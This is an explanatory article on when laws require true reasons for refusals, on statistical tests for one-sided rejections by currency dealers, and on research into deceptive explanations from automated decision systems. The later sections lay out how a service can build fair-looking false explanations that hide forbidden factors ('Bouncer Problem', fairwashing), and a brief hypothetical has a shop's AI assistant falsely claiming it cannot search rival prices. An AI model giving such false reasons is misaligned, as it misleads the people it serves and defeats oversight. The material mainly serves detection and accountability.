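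Another reply is that clients get tighter spreads in return. Lambert, who is critical of added delays, accepts that this is true of some dealers. FX Markets' *Last look add-on is disappearing. Is that good for the market?* reported that, when the delays began to disappear, market participants disagreed about whether clients would be better off. Some respondents in 2017 had argued that properly informed clients should make that choice themselves. But to choose between a tight spread with many rejections and a wider one with few, a client would need to know how often each dealer rejects, and the standard form doesn't include that question.

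## When does the law require a true reason for an automated refusal?

United States federal law requires lenders to explain why they turned down a loan, whereas the code that asks currency dealers for truthful reasons is voluntary. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and it requires online platforms to explain why they removed a user's post. These laws differ in how much the refuser must reveal and in who can check whether the explanation is true.

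### Credit denials in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender must tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a scoring system made the decision.

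Under Regulation B, a lender can't tell rejected applicants only that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. A chatbot's "This request goes against my guidelines" would be too vague by the same standard.

The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the regulation. A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car.

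Other parts of the interpretation block particular kinds of false reason:

- A lender that had enough information to decide can't blame an incomplete application.
- If an applicant passes the scoring system but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review.
- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact.
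- A list of the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score is not enough, because it explains the score and may not explain the lender's decision.

The rule about employees' reviews would also suit AI systems in which either a filter or a model can refuse a request, because it requires whoever refuses to identify the stage that stopped the request.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A lender could therefore secretly hold one applicant to a higher pass mark and still name an accurate factor. The discrimination ban would apply if the lender had set the higher mark because of a protected trait such as race, but the notice would not reveal the higher mark.

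The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The circular was the bureau's plainest statement on complex algorithms, but the bureau withdrew it on May 12, 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group. The official interpretation is still in effect, and the Federal Reserve publishes a version with amendments that took effect two months after the withdrawal. The interpretation requires lenders to describe the actual factors and contains no exception for models that are hard to understand.

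### A denial with the wrong reason

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for four factors and requires a total of 200. One factor is where the applicant shops, which the lender infers from card records. An applicant scores 170, and the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 62 | 60 | 75 |
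| Debt compared with income | 53 | 50 | 55 |
| Length of employment | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Where the applicant shops | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| **Total** | **170** | **200** | **220** |

The bureau accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, or furthest below all applicants. Shopping comes first under both methods, with a shortfall of 30 points against people who barely passed and 25 against all applicants. Length of employment comes second under the first method, and payment history comes second under the second. The lender therefore has some freedom over the lesser reasons, but it can't leave out shopping.

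The lender's notice is a standard form with a checklist. Shopping isn't on the list, so an employee ticks "length of employment". Regulation B's sample forms contain such checklists, but the regulation's instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, tell lenders to add their own common reasons. Ticking a listed reason does not satisfy the law if the listed reasons are not the factors the lender used.

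This applicant did lose a few points for length of employment, so the employee did not make the reason up entirely, but it did not cause the refusal. Suppose the most anyone can score for employment is 60 points. Even with all 60, the applicant would have reached only 195, and the lender would still have refused. With the average shopping score of applicants who barely passed, the applicant would have reached 200 and got the loan.

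The applicant can't see any of this. Someone who recently changed jobs would probably believe the notice, and might wait two years before applying again. A second refusal would raise suspicion, but by then the applicant's finances and the lender's model might both have changed.

An examiner with the scorecard could find the mismatch in minutes by repeating the arithmetic. With a more complex model, the examiner could rerun the application, changing the length of employment in one run and the shopping record in another. The factors may interact, so the examiner may also need to change several together.

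The examiner could also check the lender's past notices. If the lender's model scores shopping habits but thousands of denial notices never mention them, either the factor hardly matters or the lender is leaving it out. The examiner could find out which by counting how often shopping habits caused the largest shortfall.

Federal agencies enforce these rules, and an applicant can sue. But the notice doesn't include the scorecard, so someone must first suspect a problem and then obtain the lender's records. The regulation also doesn't require each principal reason to have determined the decision on its own. If an applicant fell ten points short on each of three factors, the lender could properly list all three, even though improving any one of them might not have changed the decision.

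### The €10 phone contract

The same problem arose under European law when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy.

CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was "contrary to the facts".

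The company also argued that trade secrets protected it from having to reveal more. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it, saying the company had already told her enough. She challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A general description of the scoring system would not be enough if the company had used something else in her case. If the actual profile differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

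The explanation must be concise and understandable, and it must let the person see which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

A lender that followed that suggestion would come close to giving the operative cause. In the loan example, a truthful lender would have to say that a different shopping record would have secured the loan and that a longer time in the job would not. To keep citing employment as the reason, the lender would have to make a specific false claim, which anyone with access to the model could test.

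CK herself might not be able to test such a claim. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to check the company's account. The CJEU did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right to an explanation.

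An outsider with legal powers can therefore compare the explanation with the system, a check that currency clients lack under the voluntary code. But the process can be slow. The ruling came more than five years after CK had won her judgment, and it sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 contract for that long. Other customers may still benefit, since Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling within two weeks.

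Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the score it had produced, although the phone operator had refused the contract. This makes sense because an operator that received only a score could not have explained it. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It may not apply if an employee makes a genuine decision with help from a score.

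### The AI Act and its delayed rules

The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that made a decision "on the basis of the output from" a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

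The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. This is less exact than Regulation B's requirement to state the factors actually used. An organisation might describe the main elements as income, debts and employment without stating which one led to the refusal. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the standard from CK's case should apply here too. It calls for official guidelines requiring explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach and complain to the authority that supervises AI products.

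Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right. A person refused credit by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of that older right.

Its start date is also not entirely certain. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment to the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026. That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so formally the right already applies.

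But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could argue that no system has that status until December 2027. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an older scoring system without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. None of this affects the GDPR, which remains the more dependable route for someone in CK's position.

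### Removed posts

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The company must state the facts it relied on, the law or term it applied, and whether it used automated tools. Users can challenge the decision through the platform's complaints system or an outside dispute body.

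Online platforms, except the smallest, must also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use the database to see which reasons a platform gives most often and to compare the totals with the platform's own published reports. Currency clients have no comparable database, because a dealer gives its reason for a rejection only to the client concerned.

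A discrepancy between the platform's two accounts would show that at least one is wrong, but agreement would prove less because the platform supplied both. The database does not contain the removed posts, so a researcher can't judge whether a post filed under "hate speech" was hateful or merely criticised the platform. An investigator would need the post and the platform's internal records to find out why it was removed.

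### Does any of this reach a chatbot?

For most chatbot refusals, none of these laws requires a true reason. A shopping assistant that declines to compare kettle prices isn't refusing credit, removing a post or making a decision with legal effects. A chatbot that declines to answer a medical question might affect someone's health, but Article 86 would apply only if an organisation had used a high-risk system to make a decision about that person.

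But these laws can apply when a chatbot controls access to something they protect. Suppose a bank's chatbot asks about a customer's finances and replies that the bank would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. The CFPB treats a reply like this as a denial, even if the customer was only making enquiries, so the bank would owe the customer a notice with accurate reasons. In Europe, if a chatbot rejected a loan on its own, the customer could have the right that CK used.

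European law also encourages some refusals without requiring an explanation for them. From December 2, 2026, the AI Act bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, and the European Parliament and Council list "refusal training" among the possible safeguards. A developer can satisfy that part of the law with a model that refuses reliably, whatever reason the model gives.

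The same amendment could help investigators examine how a chatbot works. The EU's AI Office supervises many products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can order these companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and can fine companies that give misleading answers. However, these powers serve to enforce the AI Act, which gives users no general right to learn why a chatbot refused them.

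Ordinary consumer law may come closest to requiring a true reason. BEUC notes that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could apply to AI-driven decisions that involve misleading practices. If a shop's AI assistant falsely told customers that it couldn't look up rival prices, and they bought the shop's kettle as a result, a regulator could treat the statement as misleading. The regulator would still need evidence that the assistant had a working search tool. The shop could also avoid the problem by having the assistant decline without giving a reason.

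## How can rejection records reveal a hidden asymmetry?

A currency client usually can't inspect its dealer's price check, but a client that sends thousands of requests a year knows which ones failed and can look up how prices were moving at the time. If the dealer secretly rejects only the trades that have turned against it, requests will fail far more often after prices move in the client's favor than after they move in the dealer's.

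### The records a client needs

The client needs to know when it sent each request and when the dealer received and answered it. The Investment Association's *IA Position Paper on Last Look* (2019), written for British investment managers, asks for these times to the millisecond, and for the currencies, amount, direction and price, on rejected requests as well as completed trades. Many managers use software that splits a large order into small ones. A manager who sees only the overall result can't tell which small orders a dealer refused.

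The client also needs to know the market price at each moment, but no public record covers all currency quotes and trades. In *Managing Informational Asymmetries in Foreign Exchange Markets* (2017), Norges Bank Investment Management therefore asks for timestamps accurate enough for clients to audit a dealer against the prices at which dealers trade with each other.

Let *m* be the change in price between the dealer's quote and its decision, counted as positive when it hurts the dealer. If a client asks to buy euros at 1.1000 dollars and the price is 1.1001 when the dealer decides, *m* is plus one pip. If the client is selling euros, the same rise helps the dealer, and *m* is minus one pip. A symmetric check rejects a request when the price has moved by more than the dealer's tolerance *t* in either direction (|*m*| > *t*), while an asymmetric check rejects it only when the price has moved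 by more than *t* against the dealer (*m* > *t*).

### Why rates matter and counts mislead

Both checks accept a request when the price has barely moved, so those requests can't distinguish them. The client should compare the requests where *m* was above *t* with those where it was below minus *t*. A symmetric check rejects about the same share of each group, while an asymmetric check rejects most of the group that would hurt the dealer and almost none of the other group.

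A two-proportion test measures whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose *n*₁ requests followed large moves against the dealer, which rejected a share *p*₁ of them, and *n*₂ requests followed large moves in its favour, of which it rejected a share *p*₂. If *p* is the share rejected in both groups together, then

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ).

If the dealer treats both directions alike, *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. When either group is very small, an exact test is safer than this approximation.

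The numbers in the next table are invented. The fair dealer rejects 90% of each group rather than all of it, because the client's estimate of the price won't always match the dealer's.

| Price move | Requests | Rejections by a fair dealer | Rejections by a one-sided dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the dealer by more than *t* | 900 | 810 (90%) | 810 (90%) |
| In the dealer's favour by more than *t* | 100 | 90 (90%) | 5 (5%) |
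| *z* | | 0 | about 21 |

The fair dealer made 810 rejections after moves against itself and 90 after moves in its favour because the requests were already imbalanced. It applied the same rule to both groups, but a client that counted only rejections could wrongly conclude that it hadn't.

Such an imbalance can easily arise when a fast client trades on stale quotes, because most prices will then move against its dealers. It can also arise when a slower client splits a big purchase among many dealers, because each of them may then have to buy euros and push the price up. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee advises clients who have frequent price-check rejections to examine the market impact of their own trades.

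The same problem affects a simpler test based on money. Lambert (2021), in *A Glimpse Inside the Strange World of Last Look*, reports that some people in the industry want clients to add up what rejections cost them over a month and challenge their dealers if the gains and losses don't balance. But suppose each request in the table was for 1 million euros and each move was one pip, worth $100. The fair dealer's 810 harmful rejections would cost the client $81,000, and the 90 helpful ones would save it $9,000. The client would be $72,000 worse off even though the dealer was symmetric. It might have good reason to trade differently, but the loss would not be evidence of a hidden rule.

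The test also assumes that the requests are independent. Fifty requests sent in the same tenth of a second share one price move, so the client should count them as a single event. Otherwise the result will look more statistically significant than it is. A client that tests 25 dealers at the 5% level should expect to flag about one of them by chance.

### Finding the tolerance

The client often doesn't know *t*. The Investment Association wants dealers to state it in their terms of business, and the American bank Northern Trust offers to tell clients its price tolerances on request. A client who doesn't have this figure can sort its requests into narrow bands by the size and direction of *m* and calculate the rejection rate in each. The rate should jump where the move passes the tolerance. A symmetric check produces a jump on both sides of zero, while an asymmetric check produces one only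 on the side that hurts the dealer.

The jump will be blurred because the dealer measures the price in its own way. Barzykin notes that most currency dealers check a request against their own stream of quotes, which may move because the market has moved or because the dealer has its own reasons to revise them. For example, a dealer that wants to buy euros may raise its quotes slightly. Tolerances can also differ between currencies or times of day, so the client should compare requests for the same currencies at similar times of day before combining the results.

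### When one-sided rejections are fair

When the price moves in their favour, some dealers give the client a better price instead of rejecting the trade. This is called price improvement. Under the "fair" rule in Barzykin's paper, the dealer rejects a trade if the price has moved against it by more than the tolerance. If the price has moved that far in its favour, the dealer accepts the trade, keeps the gain up to the tolerance and gives the client the rest.

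Suppose the tolerance is half a pip, the client asks to buy 1 million euros at 1.1000, and the price falls to 1.0999. The dealer fills the order at 1.09995, which gives each side $50 of the $100 gain. This dealer never rejects a trade when the price moves in its favour, so the two-proportion test would flag it as one-sided. The client also has to check the prices of its accepted trades. If the client received the rebates, the dealer has shared its largest gains, though the client still bears the cost of the rejections.

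A dealer's overall rejection rate doesn't reliably show which rule it uses. In Barzykin's main comparison, which assumes an unusually long delay of one second, a dealer free to reject as it likes rejects 33% of requests, while a dealer with the fair rule rejects 17%. Both reject less when clients respond to rejections by sending fewer requests, and with the strongest response in the comparison the rates fall to 6% and 5%. A fair dealer whose clients respond weakly can even reject more requests (13%) than an unconstrained dealer whose clients respond more strongly (10%).

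### Testing the stated reason

Rejection records can also be evidence against the reason a dealer gives. A technical fault doesn't depend on which way the price moved, so it should cause rejections about as often after moves that hurt the dealer as after equally large moves that helped it.

Faults may be more common in volatile markets, when systems have more messages to handle, so a dealer could plausibly blame volatility for extra faults after large price moves. But volatility increases moves in both directions, so the auditor can allow for it by comparing faults after moves of similar size in opposite directions.

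In this invented example, each of two dealers receives 2,000 requests, 500 in each row, and describes 60 rejections as technical.

| Price move | Dealer A's "technical" rejections | Dealer B's "technical" rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Small, against the dealer | 5 | 5 |
| Small, in the dealer's favour | 5 | 5 |
| Large, against the dealer | 25 | 45 |
| Large, in the dealer's favour | 25 | 5 |

Both dealers report technical failures on 1% of requests after small moves and 5% after large ones. Volatility could explain either dealer's total, but not why 45 of Dealer B's 50 failures after large moves saved the dealer money. If each failure had been equally likely to follow a move in either direction, the chance of at least 45 saving the dealer money would be about 1 in 475 million.

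The comparison depends on each row having the same number of requests. If 90% of the requests had followed moves against the dealer, real faults would have produced the same split of 45 and 5.

A better objection is that a rush of orders could cause both the fault and the price move. Suppose hundreds of clients try to buy euros at once. Their orders overload the dealer's server and push up the price, so real failures cluster on moves that hurt the dealer. To check this, an auditor can look at requests to *sell* euros that reached the same server at the same time. An overloaded server should fail on those too, whereas an asymmetric price check would let them through. A trading platform with many clients could make this comparison, but a client that was only buying couldn't.

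The direction test misses some false reasons. A dealer could run a symmetric price check and blame every rejection on a technical fault. Rejections would then be equally common in both directions, so the label would pass the test despite always being false. The size of the price moves might still reveal the price check, because it makes rejections jump suddenly at the tolerance, whereas faults should become gradually more common as markets get busier.

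Other reasons can be tested in similar ways, if they are specific enough. The Investment Association proposes a standard list of codes that includes price tolerance, credit and latency. Each implies something about the records:

| Stated reason | What the records should contain if it is true |
|---|---|
| Price tolerance | A move larger than the tolerance |
| Credit | Failures that depend on the client's trade sizes and open positions, and not on price moves of the same size |
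| Latency | An unusually long delay before the dealer received the request |
| Client's arbitrage | A client that habitually closes its trades at a profit almost at once |

Rejections coded as latency need careful checking, because Barclays staff used the word "latency" to hide the bank's own delay. The timestamps can distinguish a slow network, which lengthens the time between sending and receipt, from a deliberate pause, which comes after receipt.

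An accusation of arbitrage is also easy to check against how the client trades. Cartea (2016) points out in *Foreign exchange trading* that Barclays applied last look even to orders that a person had to place by hand after seeing a price. Those orders could not have been latency arbitrage, which requires buying and selling within about a second.

When Northern Trust rejects a trade during last look, it sends the client the notice "Rejected at Broker Option". The bank is disclosing that it used its discretion, which is more honest than blaming an error. But no pattern of price moves could contradict the notice, because a broker may exercise an option for any reason.

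### Slow rejections

Response times can provide evidence of an asymmetry even when the tolerance is unknown. Suppose a dealer accepts a trade as soon as the price makes it profitable and otherwise keeps waiting. Its acceptances will tend to be faster than its rejections, which come only when it gives up. Defenders of this practice told Lambert that they were giving the trade "more time to come into court".

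Lambert obtained one client's figures for a month of euro-dollar trading with 25 dealers on a major platform. The client placed most of its trades through a screen, so it was probably not relying on speed. Acceptances took just under 49 milliseconds on average and rejections just over 169. Seven dealers took longer to reject than to accept. The gap was less than 20 milliseconds for two of them and about 100 to 250 for four others. The seventh accepted in 21.5 milliseconds and took almost 2.4 seconds to reject, more than 110 times as long.

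If prices move randomly, the size of a typical move grows with the square root of time. A typical move over 2.4 seconds would be about ten times as large as one over 21.5 milliseconds, so the dealer had far more opportunity to see which way the trade would turn out.

However, an average can hide what happened to individual requests. If 92 out of 100 rejections were immediate and the other eight each hung for 30 seconds because of a fault, the average would also be 2.4 seconds. The full list of response times would show whether this happened. A dealer that waits on purpose should have many slow rejections, and they should follow price moves that hurt it.

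Rejections that come faster than acceptances are less suspicious, because a dealer may turn down a request at the credit check and never reach the price check. Five dealers in the client's data had an average rejection time of zero, but only one accepted that quickly.

The client could have avoided most of the waiting. Lambert calculated that ten dealers answered in under 10 milliseconds, and that a group of just those ten would have taken an average of 3.7 milliseconds to accept a trade and 1.8 to reject one. Instead, the client gave by far the most trades to a dealer that took 38.7 milliseconds to accept and 260.9 to reject. The dealer with the second most trades took 394.5 milliseconds to accept and 657.5 to reject.

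Lambert criticises the client for rewarding slow dealers, but the figures don't include spreads or rejection rates. The slow dealers may have offered prices good enough to justify the wait, or they may have shown attractive prices that they often refused to honour. Some clients had told Lambert that certain dealers stayed at the top of the price list only by rejecting 80% to 90% of requests.

### Prices after a rejection

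A dealer could misuse a client's request both during the hold time and after rejecting it. The client can test for this by measuring how far the price moves against the client in the seconds after each rejection.

Rejection records need a fair comparison, because prices sometimes keep moving in the same direction without anyone misusing information. In one case modelled by Cartea and colleagues, a trader buys from many dealers at once, and the price keeps rising as the dealers cover their positions. A price check is better at identifying arbitrageurs in such a market, because their early profits tend to grow before the dealer decides whether to accept the trade. A continued rise after a rejection is therefore consistent with both the dealer's defence that it was stopping arbitrage and the client's suspicion that the dealer leaked or used the request.

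The client can partly separate these explanations by comparing each rejection with moments when the price had moved just as far but the client had sent no request. It can also compare dealers. If prices move against the client after one dealer's rejections but not after similar rejections by others, general momentum is a poor explanation. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee treats a consistently strong market reaction to dealing with one dealer as a possible sign of leaked information.

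### What the Norwegian fund found

Norges Bank Investment Management applied several of these measures to its own trades for its 2015 paper. It tracked each dealer's tolerances and maximum hold time, and whether the dealer's check was symmetric. It also measured how often each dealer offered the best price and how often it rejected trades, adjusting for currencies, trade size and market volatility. For rejected trades, it studied where the price went next and what the rejecting dealer then quoted. The fund asked how likely those later quotes would be if the dealer had not used what it knew.

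Rejection rates differed substantially between dealers but generally didn't depend on trade size or volatility. The fund concluded that risk management had played no significant part in the rejections. With a fixed tolerance, the rejection rate should rise sharply with volatility. If price moves follow a bell curve and the tolerance is twice the size of a typical move, an asymmetric check rejects about 2% of requests, or about 16% if volatility doubles.

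But tolerances aren't always fixed. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee notes that a dealer may set its tolerance as a percentage of the spread. Since dealers usually widen their spreads in volatile markets, the tolerance would widen too, and the rejection rate might hardly change. The fund's result is a good reason to question a dealer that cites market risk, but it doesn't rule out that explanation.

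The fund found some evidence that prices tended to move against it after rejections, though it warned that the period and currencies it had chosen might explain this. It concluded that, on average, rejected trades had not cost it disproportionately compared with the benefits of last look, and it credited competition between dealers. It published no rejection rates or sample sizes, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. The fund is also likely to get better treatment than most clients, because it is very large, monitors its dealers and chooses among them for each order.

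### What honest last look would produce

A one-sided pattern of rejections does not prove abuse. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, dealers use last look only to protect themselves from arbitrage and make no profit on average, yet their check is asymmetric. The rejection-rate test can establish which rule a dealer uses, but whether the dealer misled anyone depends on what it told its clients.

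Even an honest rule catches many innocent traders. One of the paper's examples assumes that 15% of traders are arbitrageurs and that ordinary traders bear a cost whenever a dealer rejects them. The threshold that is cheapest overall for ordinary traders cuts the spread from 0.12 to 0.065, where 1 is a typical price move between two quotes. The paper's formulas imply that dealers then reject about 16% of arbitrageurs' requests and 2% of ordinary traders'. The share of rejected requests that come from arbitrageurs is

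(0.15 × 0.16) / (0.15 × 0.16 + 0.85 × 0.02),

or a little under 60%. The other 40% or so come from ordinary traders whose prices happened to move. With a stricter threshold that share rises, because the dealer starts rejecting modest gains that anyone might make. So a dealer that tells every rejected client it was stopping arbitrage will often be wrong, even if stopping arbitrage is the real purpose of its rule.

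Under last look, ordinary traders get a narrower spread but lose their best trades, so it suits some of them better than others. Cartea writes that they are more likely to prefer it when there are many arbitrageurs, and less likely to when they need their trades to be certain and immediate. They gain only if the dealer passes its savings on to them as better prices. A client can check this by comparing the total cost of using a last-look dealer, including the cost of rejections, with the cost of trading at firm prices elsewhere.

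### When the two checks look the same

Oomen found that the difference between symmetric and asymmetric designs fades when the client "adversely selects" its dealer, meaning it tends to pick a dealer who is about to lose money on its quote. Even a client that isn't an arbitrageur can do this by always taking the best of 25 quotes, because the best quote will often come from the dealer that has been slowest to update. Barzykin calls this a "winner's curse" for the dealer.

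The two designs are hard to tell apart when prices usually move against the dealer. As an invented example, suppose the tolerance is half a pip and price moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a pip. If the average move is zero, about 1,590 out of 10,000 requests will follow a move of more than half a pip in the dealer's favour. A symmetric check rejects those requests and an asymmetric check accepts them, so the client has plenty of evidence. If the average move is instead one pip against the dealer, about 8,400 requests will follow a move of more than half a pip against it, and both checks will reject them. Only 13 or 14 will follow a move that large in its favour, and the two checks will differ only on those.

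A client in this position can hardly detect an asymmetric check from its own records, though it loses little from one. An auditor would learn more from the records of clients that trade at times unrelated to short-term price moves, such as companies paying overseas suppliers. Oomen found that with adverse selection, the client's risk depends mainly on whether the agreed terms pass price changes on to it. The auditor should therefore look for missing price improvements as well as one-sided rejections.

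### What only the dealer can see

The client's records omit much of what a dealer does before deciding on a request. Norges Bank Investment Management lists eight things a dealer might do while the client waits for an answer, from checking credit to telling the dealer's main trading desk about the request and letting that desk adjust its positions.

The client can't see the dealer's own holdings either. A dealer that already has too few euros may reject a client's purchase that it would have accepted an hour earlier. Those rejections could look random in the client's data.

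The client's data also doesn't show intent, which e-mails revealed at Barclays. Dealer B's 45 suspicious failures would justify asking for its server logs, which should record whether anything broke at those moments, but the client may need a regulator or a court to obtain them.

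## Can a single explanation expose a false reason?

Someone whose loan application fails usually has one refusal and one stated reason, whereas a currency client can compare thousands of requests. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that one explanation is never enough to expose a careful liar. They compare the refuser to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives an acceptable reason, such as their white shoes. The person at the door can confirm that their shoes are white, but not that the bouncer turns away everyone who wears white shoes.

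### The second rule

The proof concerns a service that answers yes or no, such as a lender's model. Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about each applicant into legitimate features and forbidden ones, which the service wants to keep out of its explanations. The law may ban their use, or the service may want to hide them from competitors. The deception has three steps:

1. The service decides the request with its real rule, which uses both kinds of feature.
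2. It builds a second rule that uses only legitimate features and gives this applicant the same answer.
3. It explains the second rule and sends that explanation with the decision.

The explanation cites only true facts about the applicant, and it fits the decision. An honest service that used the second rule could have sent the same message, so the applicant can't tell the two services apart.

The service can always find a second, legitimate rule that refuses the applicant. In the extreme case, the rule could refuse anyone with exactly this applicant's legitimate features and accept everyone else. That rule would be hard to explain convincingly, but there are many others. Every legitimate rule that accepts the applicant has an opposite that reverses all its answers and so refuses the applicant. Half of all possible legitimate rules therefore refuse the applicant, although many of them would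 sound absurd.

Le Merrer and Trédan also give a practical method for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The service deletes each question about a forbidden feature and keeps the branch this applicant would have followed. The shorter tree reaches the same answer without mentioning the forbidden feature.

The proof requires the service to give, with every refusal, a reason that would be enough to produce it. The rules for US denial notices are less strict. A notice can name a factor without explaining how it counted, which makes it easier for a dishonest lender to give a false reason.

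### Four loan applicants

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least €30,000 but secretly refuses everyone aged 60 or over, even though it is forbidden to use age.

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €45,000 | 3 | 62 | Refused |
| Ben | €28,000 | 8 | 35 | Refused |
| Carla | €52,000 | 6 | 41 | Approved |
| David | €45,000 | 3 | 38 | Approved |

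The lender tells Ana that it refuses anyone with less than five years in their job. It tells Ben, truthfully, that his income is too low. If Ana, Ben and Carla compare their cases, they will find nothing wrong, because a lender that required both an income of €30,000 and five years in a job would have made the same three decisions.

David's approval contradicts the stated reason, because he has the same income and time in his job as Ana, and a rule based only on those facts would have to treat them alike. Le Merrer and Trédan call two requests with the same legitimate features but different decisions an incoherent pair. They proved that a service using only legitimate features never produces such a pair. If the decisions depend on forbidden features, at least one such pair must exist among the possible requests.

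The lender gave Ana a definite rule, so David's approval would contradict it even if his income were different. Approving someone who earned more would not contradict a vaguer reason, such as "your income and employment history were not strong enough".

The lender might still claim another legitimate fact, such as a missed payment, separated Ana from David. The proof assumes the auditor knows every feature the service uses, which is often unrealistic. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research that found up to 893 features in Facebook's ad placement system. The auditor must also be sure the lender didn't change its rule between the two requests.

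### How many requests it takes

To measure how often these pairs occur, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. Each record had 24 features and a label of good or bad credit risk. They treated four features as forbidden, replaced a customer's values for them with another customer's, and counted how often the network's answer changed.

| Feature swapped | Swaps that changed the answer | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a conflict |
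|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | about 1,700 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 330 |
| Employment | 1.86% | about 250 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | about 200 |
| All four together | 4.25% | about 106 |

If a share *p* of swaps changes the answer and the tests are independent, 99% confidence requires ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*) pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers for 99% confidence, from 160 pairs for all four features to 2,555 for sex and status, but by this formula those numbers correspond to 99.9%.

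Setting one forbidden feature to a random value produced more conflicts (8.09%), but the service may recognise such artificial profiles as tests, and it can limit how many requests each user sends. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little chance of catching the deception. A regulator that can submit a few hundred test applications has a much better chance.

The networks in this experiment learned from ordinary bank records, and heavier discrimination would be easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applications from one group but only 30% of otherwise identical applications from another. If it never favours the second group, 30% of matched pairs will conflict, and checking 13 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one conflict. But finding no conflict doesn't prove the lender is honest, because it might use the forbidden feature only rarely.

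### Explanations built to look fair

A service that invents a new rule for each applicant risks contradicting itself, so it might look for one innocent rule that fits nearly everyone. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how to find one. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women were 13 percentage points apart. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. A company could show this list to an auditor as an account of how its model works.

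The remaining 9.2% of people could expose the company, because the list predicts a different decision from the one they received. But honest explanations of complex models are often approximations too, so the company could say the mismatches come from simplifying the model.

Individual complaints are easier to deflect. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the model. For each, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had no gap between men and women among people with similar records.

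In the 2019 experiments, the misleading lists fitted new people slightly less well, which suggested that a deception might weaken as more people complained. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that misleading explanations could also justify later decisions about people outside the original group, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

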